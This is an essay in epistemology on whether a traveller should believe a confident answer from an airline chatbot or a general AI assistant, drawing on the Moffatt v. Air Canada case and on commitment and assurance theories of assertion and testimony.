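# Whether to believe what an AI assistant tells you: assertion, commitment and reasons for trust

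## The decision a user faces and the ideas needed to make it

AI assistants are products that answer users' questions in conversation. Some, such as ChatGPT and Claude, take questions on almost anything, while airlines, banks and shops run narrower ones on their own websites. Most now run on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of it. An assistant's provider is the company that makes it or offers it to the public under its own name. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe these systems as rivals to search engines for questions that take some interpreting. A search engine returns a list of pages and lets the user see who wrote them, whereas an assistant returns a sentence like one a well-informed person might write. A person who states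 something is normally accountable for its truth, and many philosophers think this gives the hearer a reason to believe it. It is disputed whether anyone is accountable in this way for an assistant's sentence.

Suppose a traveller has to fly to a funeral tomorrow. The airline sells reduced bereavement fares, and she wants to know whether she can pay full price now and claim the reduction after the flight. She asks the chatbot on the airline's website, then a general-purpose assistant whose provider has no connection with the airline. Both reply with a confident "yes".

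A similar case arose in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt consulted Air Canada's chatbot after a grandmother's death. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, reports that the chatbot told customers who had already travelled to submit their tickets within 90 days. Its reply linked to an Air Canada page that said the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Following the link would have revealed the contradiction, but not which rule was correct. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38, and the tribunal put the loss at $650.88. It found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable, because a customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

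### Four things the traveller can do

She can accept the answer, check it first, suspend judgment or reject it. Accepting means believing that she can claim the reduction later, and rejecting means believing that she cannot. Thinking poorly of chatbots is a reason not to accept the "yes", but it isn't by itself a reason to reject it, because a source that is right about half the time on yes-or-no questions supports neither answer.

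Neutrality lies between the two. Jane Friedman, in *Suspended Judgment*, treats it as an attitude of being undecided about which side is true, and not just as a lack of belief. McGrath, in *Being Neutral*, distinguishes suspending judgment from refraining from it. Suspending judgment means putting it off with some aim in view, as the traveller does if she waits for the airline's phone line to open. Refraining means leaving the judgment unmade on purpose. Anyone who suspends judgment also refrains from it, but a person can refrain without planning to return to the question. For example, the traveller might decide that the saving is not worth the trouble, pay the full fare and forget the matter. For most of her purposes, it is enough to use neutrality in the broad sense, which means that she has considered the answer and takes neither side.

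The traveller may check an answer because she is undecided, but she may also check an answer she already believes. Woodard's *Why Double-Check?* argues that this is rational even for people who know the answer. In one of Woodard's cases, a woman who knows that she locked her door walks back and tries it, just to be sure. In other cases, people want a belief that later doubts will not easily dislodge, or one that a second method has confirmed. Several philosophers, including Friedman, disagree and hold that a person who knows the answer to a question ought not to still be investigating it. On either view, the traveller has to check before she pays if the check is to affect what she buys.

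### Assertion and testimony

To assert something is to claim that it is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives the example "There is beer in the fridge", which would normally be an assertion, whereas a speaker would use other sentences about the same beer to ask a question, express a wish or give an order. A common short definition of asserting is presenting something as true, but this is loose because a person who guesses also does so, in a weaker way. Hearers recognise assertions by surface features such as the grammatical form of a statement, and both of the traveller's answers have them. Philosophers disagree about what else an assertion requires.

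In the passage the tribunal quoted, Air Canada's actual chatbot asked customers who had already travelled and wanted to apply for the reduced rate to "kindly do so within 90 days". Grammatically, this is a conditional request rather than an assertion. No sentence in the passage states that the airline grants reductions after travel, although the request makes little sense unless it does. The plain "yes" in the traveller's case avoids this complication.

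In philosophy, testimony is telling someone something, in court or elsewhere, considered as a source of the hearer's belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, much of what anyone knows about history, science or politics comes from it. Most accounts require the speaker to assert something. Jennifer Lackey's account, which the entry summarises, distinguishes what a speaker does from what a hearer receives. On her account, a communication can be testimony for the hearer if she reasonably takes it to convey information, whatever the speaker intended. A chatbot's reply would meet that condition more easily than one about intentions, but it would still have to be an act of communication, and whether it is one is disputed.

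An older disagreement is about what a hearer needs before she may believe testimony at all. Reductionists require positive reasons for thinking the source reliable, and those reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. Non-reductionists think hearers may believe what people tell them unless there is good reason for doubt. A visitor who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the reply, though she knows next to nothing about the stranger, which is awkward for reductionists. Non-reductionists have to explain why a reader seems careless if he believes an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, even when nothing in the post looks wrong.

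The traveller's situation resembles both. She needs some record of how the assistant has performed under the reductionist rule. The other rule might let her accept the answer at first, but she would lose that right if she opened a link that contradicted it. But the presumptive right may not extend to assistants. The view goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who based it partly on a natural human disposition to tell the truth. An assistant's dispositions come from its training, so a defender of the presumptive right would have to show that these can also justify presuming its answers true.

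### Trust, reliance and two kinds of reason

People rely on many things without trusting them. In Richard Holton's account, relying on something means planning on the supposition that it will happen. The traveller relies on an alarm clock to wake her for the flight. If it fails, she will be disappointed but not betrayed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* follows Annette Baier in holding that trust, unlike mere reliance, exposes a person to betrayal, or at least to being let down. Epistemic trust is trust in a source of information. It means accepting something because the source says it, without checking it oneself.

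*The Reasons of Trust* (Hieronymi, 2008) distinguishes more sharply between trusting a person and treating her statement as evidence. Suppose a friend accused of a serious mistake tells you that she did not make it. If you count her statement as good evidence because she is nearly always right about such things, Hieronymi thinks you are treating her "like a good thermometer" and not trusting her. Trust involves depending on her as someone responsible for what she tells you. The traveller could likewise accept the "yes" because such answers are usually right, or because she takes someone to have given her their word. In the second case, she needs to know who that someone is.

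Some recent work on AI avoids this difficulty. Marchal and colleagues ask whether a system is competent, open to correction and dependably honest in its behaviour, and leave its inner states aside. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) likewise examines when professionals may rely on a model's output, without attributing beliefs or intentions to the model. This approach may be all a user needs, but it does not settle whether an assistant's answer could also give her the kind of reason for belief that a friend's word does.

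Some reasons for believing a claim bear on whether it is true, such as the airline's published rule or an assistant's record on similar questions. Other reasons are practical. The flight leaves in the morning, the phone queue is an hour long, and she would be relieved if the answer were "yes", but none of this makes it more likely that the airline pays refunds after travel.

Practical reasons can still justify action. Hieronymi discusses a drama-class exercise in which a person falls backwards and relies on the group to catch her. Even if she doubts that they will, she may let herself fall for the sake of the group. Holton thinks a person can similarly decide to trust a speaker and so come to believe her. Hieronymi replies that such a belief would be unstable, because a rational person would give it up on seeing that it came from a process unconnected with its truth. If Hieronymi is right,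 the traveller's hurry may justify booking as though the answer were true, but it cannot make the answer credible.

The traveller's hurry and the money at stake also affect whether she should check. McGrath borrows the case of a patient with suspicious spots on the skin. Earlier spots proved harmless, which is good evidence that these are harmless too. But a definitive test result will arrive in a few days, so the patient has good reason to put off judgment until then. A possible loss of $650 gives the traveller a comparable reason to look further. Some philosophers go further and hold that high stakes raise the amount of evidence a justified belief requires, a position known as pragmatic encroachment. On that view, the possible loss would affect whether she may accept the answer at all, as well as whether she should check it.

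### How an assistant arrives at an answer

A model acquires most of its stored information in the first stage of training, called pre-training. Developers have it repeatedly predict the next small piece of text in an enormous collection, and adjust its internal numbers, or parameters, to make the actual next piece more probable. Anthropic describes the material for its 2026 models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which software generates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* also lists more than a million hours each of audio and video, partly as transcripts. Such a collection may well include an airline's fare rules, probably in several versions and along with its competitors' rules.

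In further training, developers score the model's answers and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more frequent. The scores can come from people who compare answers, from a program that checks results such as sums, or from a second model that grades answers against written criteria. Marchal and colleagues note that grading by a second model has extended the method to questions whose answers no program can verify. Ratings affect the manner of an answer as well as its content, because a rater who does not know whether the airline pays refunds after travel can still prefer the clearer and more assured of two replies.

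Many assistants also search the web before they answer. The software passes the retrieved text to the model, which composes a reply from that text and its stored knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page for developers, lists 30 April 2026 as the end of the model's stored knowledge, so the traveller would learn of a rule the airline changed in June only if the assistant searched for it. But the search may return another airline's page, or two pages that conflict, and according to Marchal and colleagues, how models weigh conflicting sources remains largely opaque.

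The airline's chatbot may work the same way, using the company's own documents as its source, or it may select from replies that staff wrote in advance. The user usually cannot tell which. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot.

### Calibration and the likelihood ratio

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If an assistant states 90 per cent confidence in each of 100 answers and 90 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 70 are right, it is overconfident. A user's trust can also be badly calibrated, as when a traveller feels 90 per cent sure of answers that are right 70 per cent of the time, even if the answer she is reading is true. A well-calibrated source can still be inaccurate, since an assistant that is right half the time is perfectly calibrated if it states 50 per cent confidence in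 each answer.

The likelihood ratio measures how much a particular sign tells her. It is the share of right answers that show the sign, divided by the share of wrong answers that show it. Suppose a link to the airline's own rules accompanies 80 of every 100 right answers about fares and 40 of every 100 wrong ones. The ratio is 2. To use it, she multiplies the odds she would have given before noticing the sign:

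odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

If she thought the answer as likely to be right as wrong, the link raises the odds that it is right to two to one, a probability of about 67 per cent. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A confident tone would have that ratio if it were as common among wrong answers as among right ones, and she would then learn no more from the tone of two confident answers than from that of two hesitant ones.

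### The order of the questions

The answers to both of the traveller's questions are modelled on ordinary human speech, so she needs to start there. When a person asserts something, others may criticise or penalise them if it is false, and expect them to defend it or take it back when properly challenged. She can then ask whether this commitment is itself a reason to believe the speaker, as the assurance view holds, or matters only as a sign that the speaker is probably right. Relevance theory, which explains how people interpret what others communicate, also describes how hearers judge a message and its source. This can help her see what makes an answer seem plausible to her.

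She then has to ask whether the assistant can take on such a commitment itself and, if it cannot, whether a company has done so. Her two identical answers may differ in this respect, because the airline decides who gets the refund and the other provider has no say. Whatever she concludes about responsibility, she also has to estimate how often an assistant like this one is right about a particular airline's current rules, and decide whether the reply's fluency, confidence or any explanation it includes should change that estimate. Finally, she needs to choose a check she can finish before booking.

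## Identifying what an assertion commits a speaker to

Suppose the traveller asks a clerk at the airline's desk instead of either chatbot, and the clerk says, "Yes, you can claim the reduction after you fly." If the airline then refuses to pay, she can fairly complain about what the clerk told her. If she asks on the spot whether it is really true, she can expect the clerk to give a reason for saying so. Commitment accounts explain assertion through consequences of this kind.

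### From the binding oath to the duty to give reasons

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American pragmatist, worked out the first such account around 1900. He compared asserting with swearing an affidavit, a written statement made under oath before an official. People who swear one make themselves liable to a penalty if what they say is false. Peirce thought every genuine assertion carries this liability and that the oath only makes it easier to see. In ordinary talk, the penalty is usually a loss of reputation. Nobody fixes it beforehand, but he called it "no smaller for being unnamed". *Peirce on Assertion, Speech Acts, and Taking Responsibility* collects his scattered remarks, including one on the polite phrase "I am perfectly delighted to see you". Nobody punishes a host for saying this falsely, so for Peirce it isn't an assertion.

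A clerk who falsely answered "yes" would lose some credibility but, on Peirce's account, would not have to make up the difference in fare. A maker who guarantees a kettle does have to replace it or refund the price if it fails, and Shapiro (2018) warns in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion* against treating assertion like this kind of guarantee. A penalty alone doesn't make something an assertion, since someone who bets $20 that the airline pays after travel also stands to lose if it doesn't. Peirce distinguished the two by noting that a bettor hopes the other person will take the opposite side, while an asserter wants the hearer to take the same side.

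John Searle later expressed the idea as a set of rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. A speaker who asserts a proposition (what a sentence expresses, which can be true or false) should have evidence for it, should believe it, and should not be telling the hearer something they both obviously know. A further rule makes the act an assertion by counting it as an undertaking that the proposition represents an actual state of affairs. A clerk who lies breaks the rule about belief but still gives that undertaking.

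Shapiro doubts that vouching for a claim's truth explains why people must give reasons for what they assert. A detective who says, "I'll eat my hat if it turns out Smith isn't guilty," vouches for Smith's guilt. If someone produces evidence that Smith is innocent, the detective must answer it or eat the hat. But if someone only asks why they should think Smith is guilty, "Just wait and you'll see" seems a permissible reply. The same reply is much poorer from someone who has flatly asserted that Smith is guilty.

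On Robert Brandom's account, asserting a claim means taking responsibility for justifying it when someone challenges it, and authorising others to repeat it and build on it. Once the clerk has said "yes", the traveller may tell her brother that they can both claim later. If he asks how she knows, she can refer him to the clerk.

John MacFarlane adds that a speaker who is challenged can give adequate grounds or, where appropriate, pass the question to another person whose word the speaker was relying on. A speaker who can do neither must withdraw the assertion. The clerk might open the fare rules, name the supervisor who explained them, or say, "Sorry, I shouldn't have told you that." MacFarlane also thinks speakers must retract assertions that prove untrue. Marques denies that asserters have to commit themselves to retracting and admitting error, but is arguing against MacFarlane's view that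 the truth of some claims depends on who is assessing them, and claims about fare rules are not of that kind.

*Communication as commitment sharing* (Geurts 2019) extends commitment to every kind of speech act. For Geurts, speakers mainly negotiate commitments, and only secondarily convey beliefs and intentions. In each speech act, the speaker makes a commitment to the hearer to act on some proposition. The clerk who said "yes" would therefore break a commitment by refusing the traveller's form next week on the ground that no such reduction exists. On this view, the clerk has to act on the claim as well as answer questions about it.

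### Marsili's definition

Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, puts these strands together and separates two things that earlier writers often ran into one. A speaker commits to a proposition p by performing an act that makes the speaker both

- accountable for p, so that others may criticise or otherwise sanction the speaker if p is false, and
- discursively responsible for p, so that others may expect the speaker to show that p is true when they legitimately challenge it, or else to take it back.

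A speaker asserts p by uttering words whose content is p, thereby presenting p as true and thereby committing to p.

A speaker can take on either half of the commitment without the other. Marsili imagines a host who remarks at a work dinner, "I bet that they are in bed together right at this moment", about two absent colleagues. The host knows that one of them wasn't invited and the other is doing some paperwork at the host's request. The guests can blame the host for the suggestion once they find out. Yet if someone had asked "How do you know?", the host could have replied that it was only a guess. In a debating contest, by contrast, a speaker has to defend a thesis against every challenge, but nobody may blame the speaker if it is false, because everyone understands that the speaker needn't believe it.

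The requirement to present p as true answers Peter Pagin's objection that a person can commit to a proposition without asserting it. Someone can say, "I hereby commit myself to the proposition that Socrates never existed", and take on the whole commitment without having claimed that he never existed. Adding "and he did exist" would be strange but not contradictory. In a similar case from MacFarlane, a lawyer signs a contract to vindicate a client's innocence against all challenges, then tells the family at home that the client is guilty. The lawyer has not asserted two contradictory things. Marsili explains "presenting as true" by a standard of success, under which the act is correct only if the world is as the proposition describes it.

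Guesses meet that standard too, so Marsili distinguishes them from assertions by which challenges a speaker has to answer. A listener may respond to either "I guess that Luca kissed Mara" or "Luca kissed Mara" with "What makes you think that?", which asks about the speaker's grounds. "Is that true?" and "Do you really know that?" challenge the claim itself. A speaker who guessed can dismiss these two questions by saying that it merely seemed likely, but a speaker who asserted the claim can't.

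"Is that true?" can be out of place even when the speaker is responsible for defending the claim. If someone says "I am uttering a sentence", everyone can already see that it is true. Marsili calls a challenge to such a claim redundant, because the speaker was responsible for showing it to be true and has already done so. Responding to the command "Eat the damn cake!" with the same challenge is illegitimate, because the speaker made no claim that anyone could expect them to defend. Only an illegitimate challenge indicates that the speaker has no discursive responsibility. Asking the clerk "Is that true?" would be redundant if the clerk turned the screen round and pointed to the rule while saying "yes", but illegitimate if the clerk said only "Fill in this form, please".

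Some false assertions deserve no blame. A person in the Middle Ages who said that the Sun revolves around the Earth had good reason to believe it, as would a clerk whose manual is a year out of date. Marsili treats these speakers as excused, and only someone who is accountable needs an excuse. A challenge can also be inappropriate because of other norms. A mourner who says in a eulogy, "I loved Josie dearly", has asserted it, although it would be unkind to interrupt and ask whether it is true. Readers of an anonymous post may have no way to find its author, but they would be entitled to criticise the author if they could. Accountability in Marsili's sense depends on what criticism would be fair, whether or not anyone can deliver it.

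### Three rival accounts

An older tradition holds that to assert something is to express a belief. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish say that the speaker also expresses an intention that the hearer share the belief. On their account, to express an attitude is to intend the hearer to take one's words as a reason to think one has it, and a liar intends this too. The oddity of "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining", which could easily be true, supports the view. The view is harder to apply to a speaker who keeps repeating a denial with no hope of convincing anyone. *Intention and commitment in speech acts* (Harris 2019) presents accounts based on such intentions as the main rival to Geurts's view.

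On this view, commitment is a by-product of expressing a belief. The traveller holds the clerk to the "yes" because it gave her reason to think that the clerk believed it. But "I believe so" expresses a belief more explicitly than "yes" and commits the clerk to less. Defenders can answer that "I believe so" suggests a weaker belief. They would then be explaining differences in commitment by degrees of confidence, but a speaker may commit herself with a flat "yes" while having little confidence.

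Robert Stalnaker models how an assertion changes a conversation. The propositions that the participants take for granted at any point are their common ground. He represents it by the context set, which contains every possible world, or complete way things might be, in which all those propositions are true. Before the clerk answers, the set includes worlds where the airline pays after travel and worlds where it doesn't. If the traveller accepts the "yes", the second group drops out, and she can go on to ask which form to use. On this model, asserting what everyone already presupposes is pointless because it removes no worlds.

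But if the clerk said "Suppose they do pay afterwards", that would remove the same worlds for the length of a conversation without the clerk vouching for anything. Stalnaker's model therefore doesn't single out assertion. Commitment can be added to the model as one more item of common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* describes Barney telling Betty that he will feed the cat, which makes it common ground between them that he has undertaken to do so. At the fare desk, this addition accounts for something that removing worlds does not, which is that the clerk and the traveller both know the clerk said it and can be held to it, even if the traveller doesn't believe it.

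Timothy Williamson defines assertion by the rule that one must assert a proposition only if one knows it. People who break the rule still make assertions, just as a footballer who handles the ball is still playing football. Three observations support this account. "It is raining but I don't know that it is raining" sounds wrong. It also seems wrong to tell someone "Your ticket did not win" solely on the grounds that the lottery had many tickets. People usually challenge an assertion by asking "How do you know?", which presupposes that the speaker does know.

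Critics find the rule too demanding. Someone who reads 4.35 from a café clock and says so seems to have spoken properly, even if the clock stopped days ago and happens to be right. A pet owner who says "I have a cat at home" an hour after thieves took the cat has also done nothing improper. Experiments have given conflicting results. John Turri told participants about Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex, and most said that she should not tell a guest she owns one. Markus Kneer instead asked whether speakers in comparable stories were permitted to make their claims, and large majorities said yes. Marsili and Alex Wiegmann traced the conflict to the word "should", which can refer either to what would serve Maria's aims or to what she is obliged to do. When they made clear that they meant obligation, answers to Turri's own stories favoured a rule requiring good reasons rather than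 knowledge. That evidence currently looks stronger, but the question is still open.

Williamson, too, says that asserters take on responsibility for the truth of what they say, but he derives this responsibility from the knowledge rule. Milić (2015), in *Asserting as Commitment to Knowing*, instead derives the rule from the claim that committing oneself to knowing a proposition counts as asserting it. Milić looks for evidence of the rule in how speakers retract a claim or disavow knowledge of it after asserting it incorrectly.

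### How sure an asserter has to be

Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, reject the strong standards altogether. In one example, Liam is 55 per cent confident that his friend John will bring Indian food to dinner and thinks Chinese, Thai and Italian less likely. If someone asks what John will bring, Liam can naturally answer "He'll bring Indian". In another, Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. If someone asks who will win, a co-worker can say "It'll be Claire", even though her chance of winning is one in four.

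Mandelkern and Dorst also argue from the way people ask for and report assertions. "What do you think will happen in the race?" is a normal way to get the answer "Joe will win", but "What are you certain of?" would be peculiar. Someone who hears of Liam's answer can report that Liam thinks John will bring Indian, but not that he is sure of it. They conclude that speakers should say the strongest thing they believe about the question, and that belief itself can be quite weak. Speakers trade accuracy against informativeness, since "John will bring something" is safer than "He'll bring Indian" but nearly useless to the listener.

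They then have to explain why nobody says "He'll bring Indian, but I'm not sure he will." They suggest that a speaker has to act as if certain while making the assertion but can stop doing so in the next sentence. They admit they don't know why such a norm would exist.

Commitment theorists can accept most of this. MacFarlane distinguishes upstream norms, which govern what a person may assert, from downstream norms, which govern what the person must do afterwards. Mandelkern and Dorst disagree with Williamson about upstream norms, while a commitment account describes downstream ones. Liam may say "He'll bring Indian" on modest evidence, but others can still ask him for his reason (it is John's favourite), and he must take the claim back if John rings from a pizzeria.

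In Mandelkern and Dorst's most extreme case, a game-show contestant admits to having no idea when the Seven Years' War began, has to answer anyway, and says, "The war started in 1760." They count this as an assertion because they apply the word to all communicative uses of declarative sentences. By Marsili's criterion it is a guess rather than an assertion, since "How do you know?" would be illegitimate after that admission. Mandelkern and Dorst would reply that sorting utterances by the norms they carry cannot prove that assertion is strong, but a commitment theorist doesn't need to prove that.

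Whichever side is right, a flat "yes" does not show the traveller how sure the clerk is, and how much it commits the clerk to depends partly on the setting. Mandelkern and Dorst point out that a shopper who asks where the butternut squash is wants a helpful answer and doesn't mind a little uncertainty. But when someone urgently needs to deposit a cheque and asks whether the bank is open, they say, a speaker who isn't sure should answer "I think it's open" and not "It's open". The traveller's question is closer to the one about the bank, because a fare and a deadline depend on the answer.

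### Hedges, guesses, quotations and implied content

The clerk's wording can lower or raise the commitment. "I think" and "probably" lower it, while "surely" and "I know" raise it. If the clerk says "I think so", the traveller may ask why, but the clerk can answer "Is that true?" with "I'm not certain." "If I had to guess, yes" lowers the commitment further and removes the duty to defend the claim. But a clerk who knows the rule and deliberately guesses the opposite is still open to blame, like the host at the dinner. "I swear you can" raises the commitment. Marsili counts it as an assertion with something added, since a clerk who swore falsely would also have claimed something false.

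Quoting a source changes what the speaker is committed to. If the clerk says, "The website says you can", the clerk is committed only to the website saying so, and showing the traveller the page is a sufficient defence even if the page is wrong. If the clerk says, "You can; it's on the website", the clerk asserts that the traveller can claim and offers the website as grounds, so the clerk's assertion is false if the page is wrong. A conditional also changes the commitment. "If yours is a bereavement fare, you can claim later" leaves open whether the traveller has such a fare.

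Speakers also convey things without saying them. Suppose the clerk answers, "Most people send the form in when they get home." The sentence is about other customers, but the traveller will gather that she can do the same, because otherwise it would not answer her question. The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of implied content an implicature. Marsili accepts that a speaker can become committed to an implicature, but holds that only explicit content can be asserted. Some philosophers call this indirect assertion, and Marsili suspects that the disagreement is mainly about terminology.

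The same goes for the request from Air Canada's chatbot, which presupposed that the airline accepts applications after travel. If a clerk had written the request, the customer could fairly have asked whether the airline really accepts such applications, and complained on learning that it never does.

### A test for commitment

Anyone who wants to know what a speaker has taken on can put three questions to the utterance:

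1. What do the words themselves state, and would the speaker have got something wrong if it were false?
2. If it is false, would it be fair to criticise the speaker for it, leaving aside excuses and the difficulty of finding the speaker?
3. May a hearer ask "Is that true?" and expect reasons, a source or a retraction? If the question seems out of place, is the matter already settled, or did the speaker never vouch for it?

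The second and third questions test for the two parts of commitment. If the answer to both is yes, the speaker is committed to the proposition. If the words also state the proposition and present it as true, the speaker has asserted it. When the words state one thing and suggest another, it helps to test each separately.

When the clerk says "Yes, you can claim the reduction after you fly", the clerk is stating a rule about when customers can claim, and is wrong if the airline has no such rule. It would then be fair to criticise the clerk, though an out-of-date manual might excuse the mistake. Nothing at an airline's information desk suggests that the reply is a guess, so the traveller may ask whether it is true and expect a proper answer. The clerk has therefore asserted that the traveller can claim after the flight. It is a separate question whether this gives the traveller a reason to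 believe it, and another whether the clerk has also committed the airline.

Suppose the customer does ask, and the clerk says, "Actually, I only started on Monday. I was guessing." The earlier "yes" was still a commitment, because the customer had no way of hearing it as a guess. The clerk has now withdrawn it, and she should look for another answer before she pays.

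## Deciding whether a commitment is a reason to believe

A clerk who says "Yes, you can claim the reduction after you fly" stands to lose something if the answer is false, and owes the traveller reasons or a retraction if she challenges it. Philosophers disagree about how this commitment should help her decide whether to believe the clerk. On the evidential view, the commitment is evidence that the answer is true, because people with something to lose tend to speak only when they are fairly sure, and people who are fairly sure are often right. On the assurance view, the clerk gives her a reason to believe the answer by taking responsibility for its truth, and that reason isn't evidence.

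### How a penalty makes speakers selective

Suppose a speaker gains b from an assertion that proves right, loses L from one that proves wrong, and neither gains nor loses by keeping quiet. If the speaker's confidence in a claim is p, asserting it brings an average gain of pb − (1 − p)L. This is more than zero only when

p > L / (b + L)

so a speaker who cares about nothing else keeps quiet below that threshold. With b = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 0.9, and the clerk says "yes" only when more than 90 per cent sure.

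But the speaker has to actually incur the penalty. If people catch only one error in ten, and the other nine bring the clerk neither gain nor loss, the average loss from an error falls from 9 to 0.9, and the threshold falls to 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. That threshold never stops the clerk from answering a yes-or-no question, because the answer the clerk thinks likelier must have a probability of at least one half. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, and the clerk stands to gain from any answer that has some chance of being right.

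An airline clerk may hear about few of his mistakes. The traveller sends in her claim weeks after the flight, another department rejects it, and the clerk is never told. She can make him more likely to hear about a mistake by asking him to put his answer in writing. If he then says, "Let me just check," he probably wasn't sure when he first said yes.

Suppose customers ask the clerk 100 questions. The clerk is 95 per cent sure of the answer to 60 of them and 60 per cent sure of the answer to the other 40, and is well calibrated at both levels. With a threshold of 0.9, the clerk answers only the 60 and gets 57 right, which is 95 per cent. With a threshold of 0.47, the clerk answers all 100 and gets 81 right. The clerk knows the same amount in both cases, and the penalty only changes which answers customers hear.

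The threshold is therefore useful to the traveller only if the clerk's confidence is well calibrated. If the clerk feels 95 per cent certain of 60 answers but only 70 per cent of them are right, the clerk still gives all 60 and gets 42 right. A heavier penalty might make this clerk answer fewer questions, but the remaining answers would not be 95 per cent accurate unless the clerk also learned which ones had been wrong.

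Other incentives can lower the threshold too. If a supervisor docks the clerk 4 for every "I don't know", the threshold falls from 0.9 to (9 − 4)/10, or 0.5. A clerk on commission gains 1 whenever a customer buys a ticket, whether or not the answer was right. If customers catch every error, this clerk still needs to be about 89 per cent sure. But if they catch only one in ten, the clerk loses an average of 0.9 for an answer known to be false, which is less than the commission, so the clerk gains by lying. Experiments on reputation are needed to measure how heavily hearers punish confident mistakes, but the same arithmetic applies to any source that gains and loses by its answers, including a model whose training penalises wrong ones.

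Several philosophers build this mechanism into their accounts of testimony. Nickel's *Assurance views of testimony* describes a version found in the work of Paul Faulkner and Sanford Goldberg. Speakers know that hearers may ask for their reasons, so they try to say only what they can justify. Hearers can work this out, which gives them an additional reason to believe what they hear. *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) gives more detail on Faulkner's account of trust. A hearer who trusts a speaker in Faulkner's sense depends on the speaker and expects that dependence to motivate the speaker to be honest. Speakers who let the hearer down risk losing their credibility and the other social benefits of being trusted.

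The commitment is therefore useful as evidence that the answer is likely to be right. If the traveller already knew that this clerk's answers about fares are right 95 per cent of the time, learning that the airline fines clerks for mistakes would give her little more reason to believe the "yes".

### Taking someone's word

Defenders of the assurance view think that a hearer who reasons only in this way misunderstands what the speaker is doing. *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman, 2005) begins with a remark by J. L. Austin, who compared telling with promising. If you make someone a promise, they may rely on it and make further promises based on it. Austin thought that if you say "I know" to someone, they may likewise say that they know, at second hand, and that you may be responsible if this gets them into trouble.

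Richard Moran gives the fullest argument that telling someone something provides its own kind of reason to believe it. The outline below applies his argument to the clerk.

1. Evidence supports a conclusion whatever anyone intends. A fingerprint shows that its owner was in the shop even if the owner never meant to leave it.
2. Words are different. "Yes, you can claim after you fly" is no reason to believe anything about refunds if the clerk is testing a microphone. It becomes one only if the clerk presents it as a claim.
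3. In telling the traveller this, the clerk knowingly offers her a reason to believe it and takes responsibility for its being one.
4. She can then look to the clerk to explain and justify the claim. She could not do that if she had merely found out what the clerk believes.
5. The reason she gets from being told is therefore different in kind from evidence, and it depends on the clerk's having freely given it.

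The argument depends mostly on the third step. Moran, in a passage Goldberg quotes, describes the epistemic value of a speaker's words as "something publicly conferred on them by the speaker". *Understanding that We're Getting Told* recounts one of Moran's illustrations, in which a photographer has taken a picture of a murder in a park. The photograph is evidence of the murder whatever the photographer thinks happened. If the photographer draws a sketch instead, a friend who sees it has a reason to believe the murder happened only because of what the photographer believes and means to convey. Moran thinks being told something is like being shown the sketch.

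Moran (2005), in *Problems of Sincerity*, explains what a hearer misses by treating an utterance as mere evidence. If speech mattered only as a guide to what the speaker believes, it would be better to see the belief directly. The ancient philosopher Plotinus imagined souls in heaven who do this and need no words, but Moran thinks they would lack something. When a friend has hurt you, you may see from their face that the remorse is real and still want an apology. By apologising, the friend owns up to the remorse and addresses it to you, which a remorseful face does not do. Similarly, the traveller might learn what the clerk believes by glancing at the clerk's private notes, but she would then have to judge for herself how far to trust that belief. A clerk who tells her takes on part of that work, and can't excuse a misleading answer by saying that she drew her own conclusions.

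Moran doesn't claim that all assertions work like this. A student who outlines the causes of the American Civil War in an exam makes assertions, but isn't asking the examiner to believe them on the student's word. Someone who guides a listener through a proof wants the steps to be convincing no matter who states them. Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* therefore distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. The examiner, having read the same books, may believe every statement in the answer without believing the student.

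Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. A speaker tells a hearer that p if the speaker asserts p, intending the hearer to gain a right to believe p by recognising this intention, and the hearer does recognise it. Other information can defeat that right. Hinchman's evidence is how people react when others decline the invitation. If you tell a man that it is noon and he doesn't think your saying so gives him any reason to believe it, he has slighted you. He hasn't necessarily slighted you if he merely overheard you telling someone else. Nor has he slighted you if he saw you bang your watch on a lamp-post, because then he mistrusts the watch.

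The traveller would therefore not be questioning the clerk's word if she said that airlines often misprint their manuals. But the clerk could fairly object if she treated the answer as no reason at all. The speaker also has obligations. On Hinchman's account, a clerk who can't give a reason when she asks for one has made an unsupported claim and has also let down the traveller in particular.

### Whether assurance bears on truth

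In *The Assurance View of Testimony*, Schmitt accepts that people constantly give and accept assurances, but doubts that this gives anyone a reason to think a claim true. If the traveller accepts an invitation to trust the clerk, she acquires some reason to trust the clerk, just as accepting a dinner invitation would give her some reason to go. Practical considerations can outweigh such a reason. If someone credibly threatened to hurt her for trusting the clerk, she would have good reason not to, but the threat would not change her reasons for thinking that the airline pays after travel.

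An offer to bear the consequences of error isn't in itself a reason to believe a claim either. Schmitt imagines a speaker who wants to flip a coin and have you believe a claim if it lands heads and its denial if it lands tails, and who offers to bear the consequences if your belief is false. The offer gives you no reason to believe either one. Suppose, likewise, that the airline promised to pay the difference in fare whenever a clerk's answer proved wrong. The traveller could then safely buy the full-price ticket even if she thought the clerk was guessing. The promise would make the answer more likely to be true only if it led the airline to train its clerks better or the clerks to be more careful.

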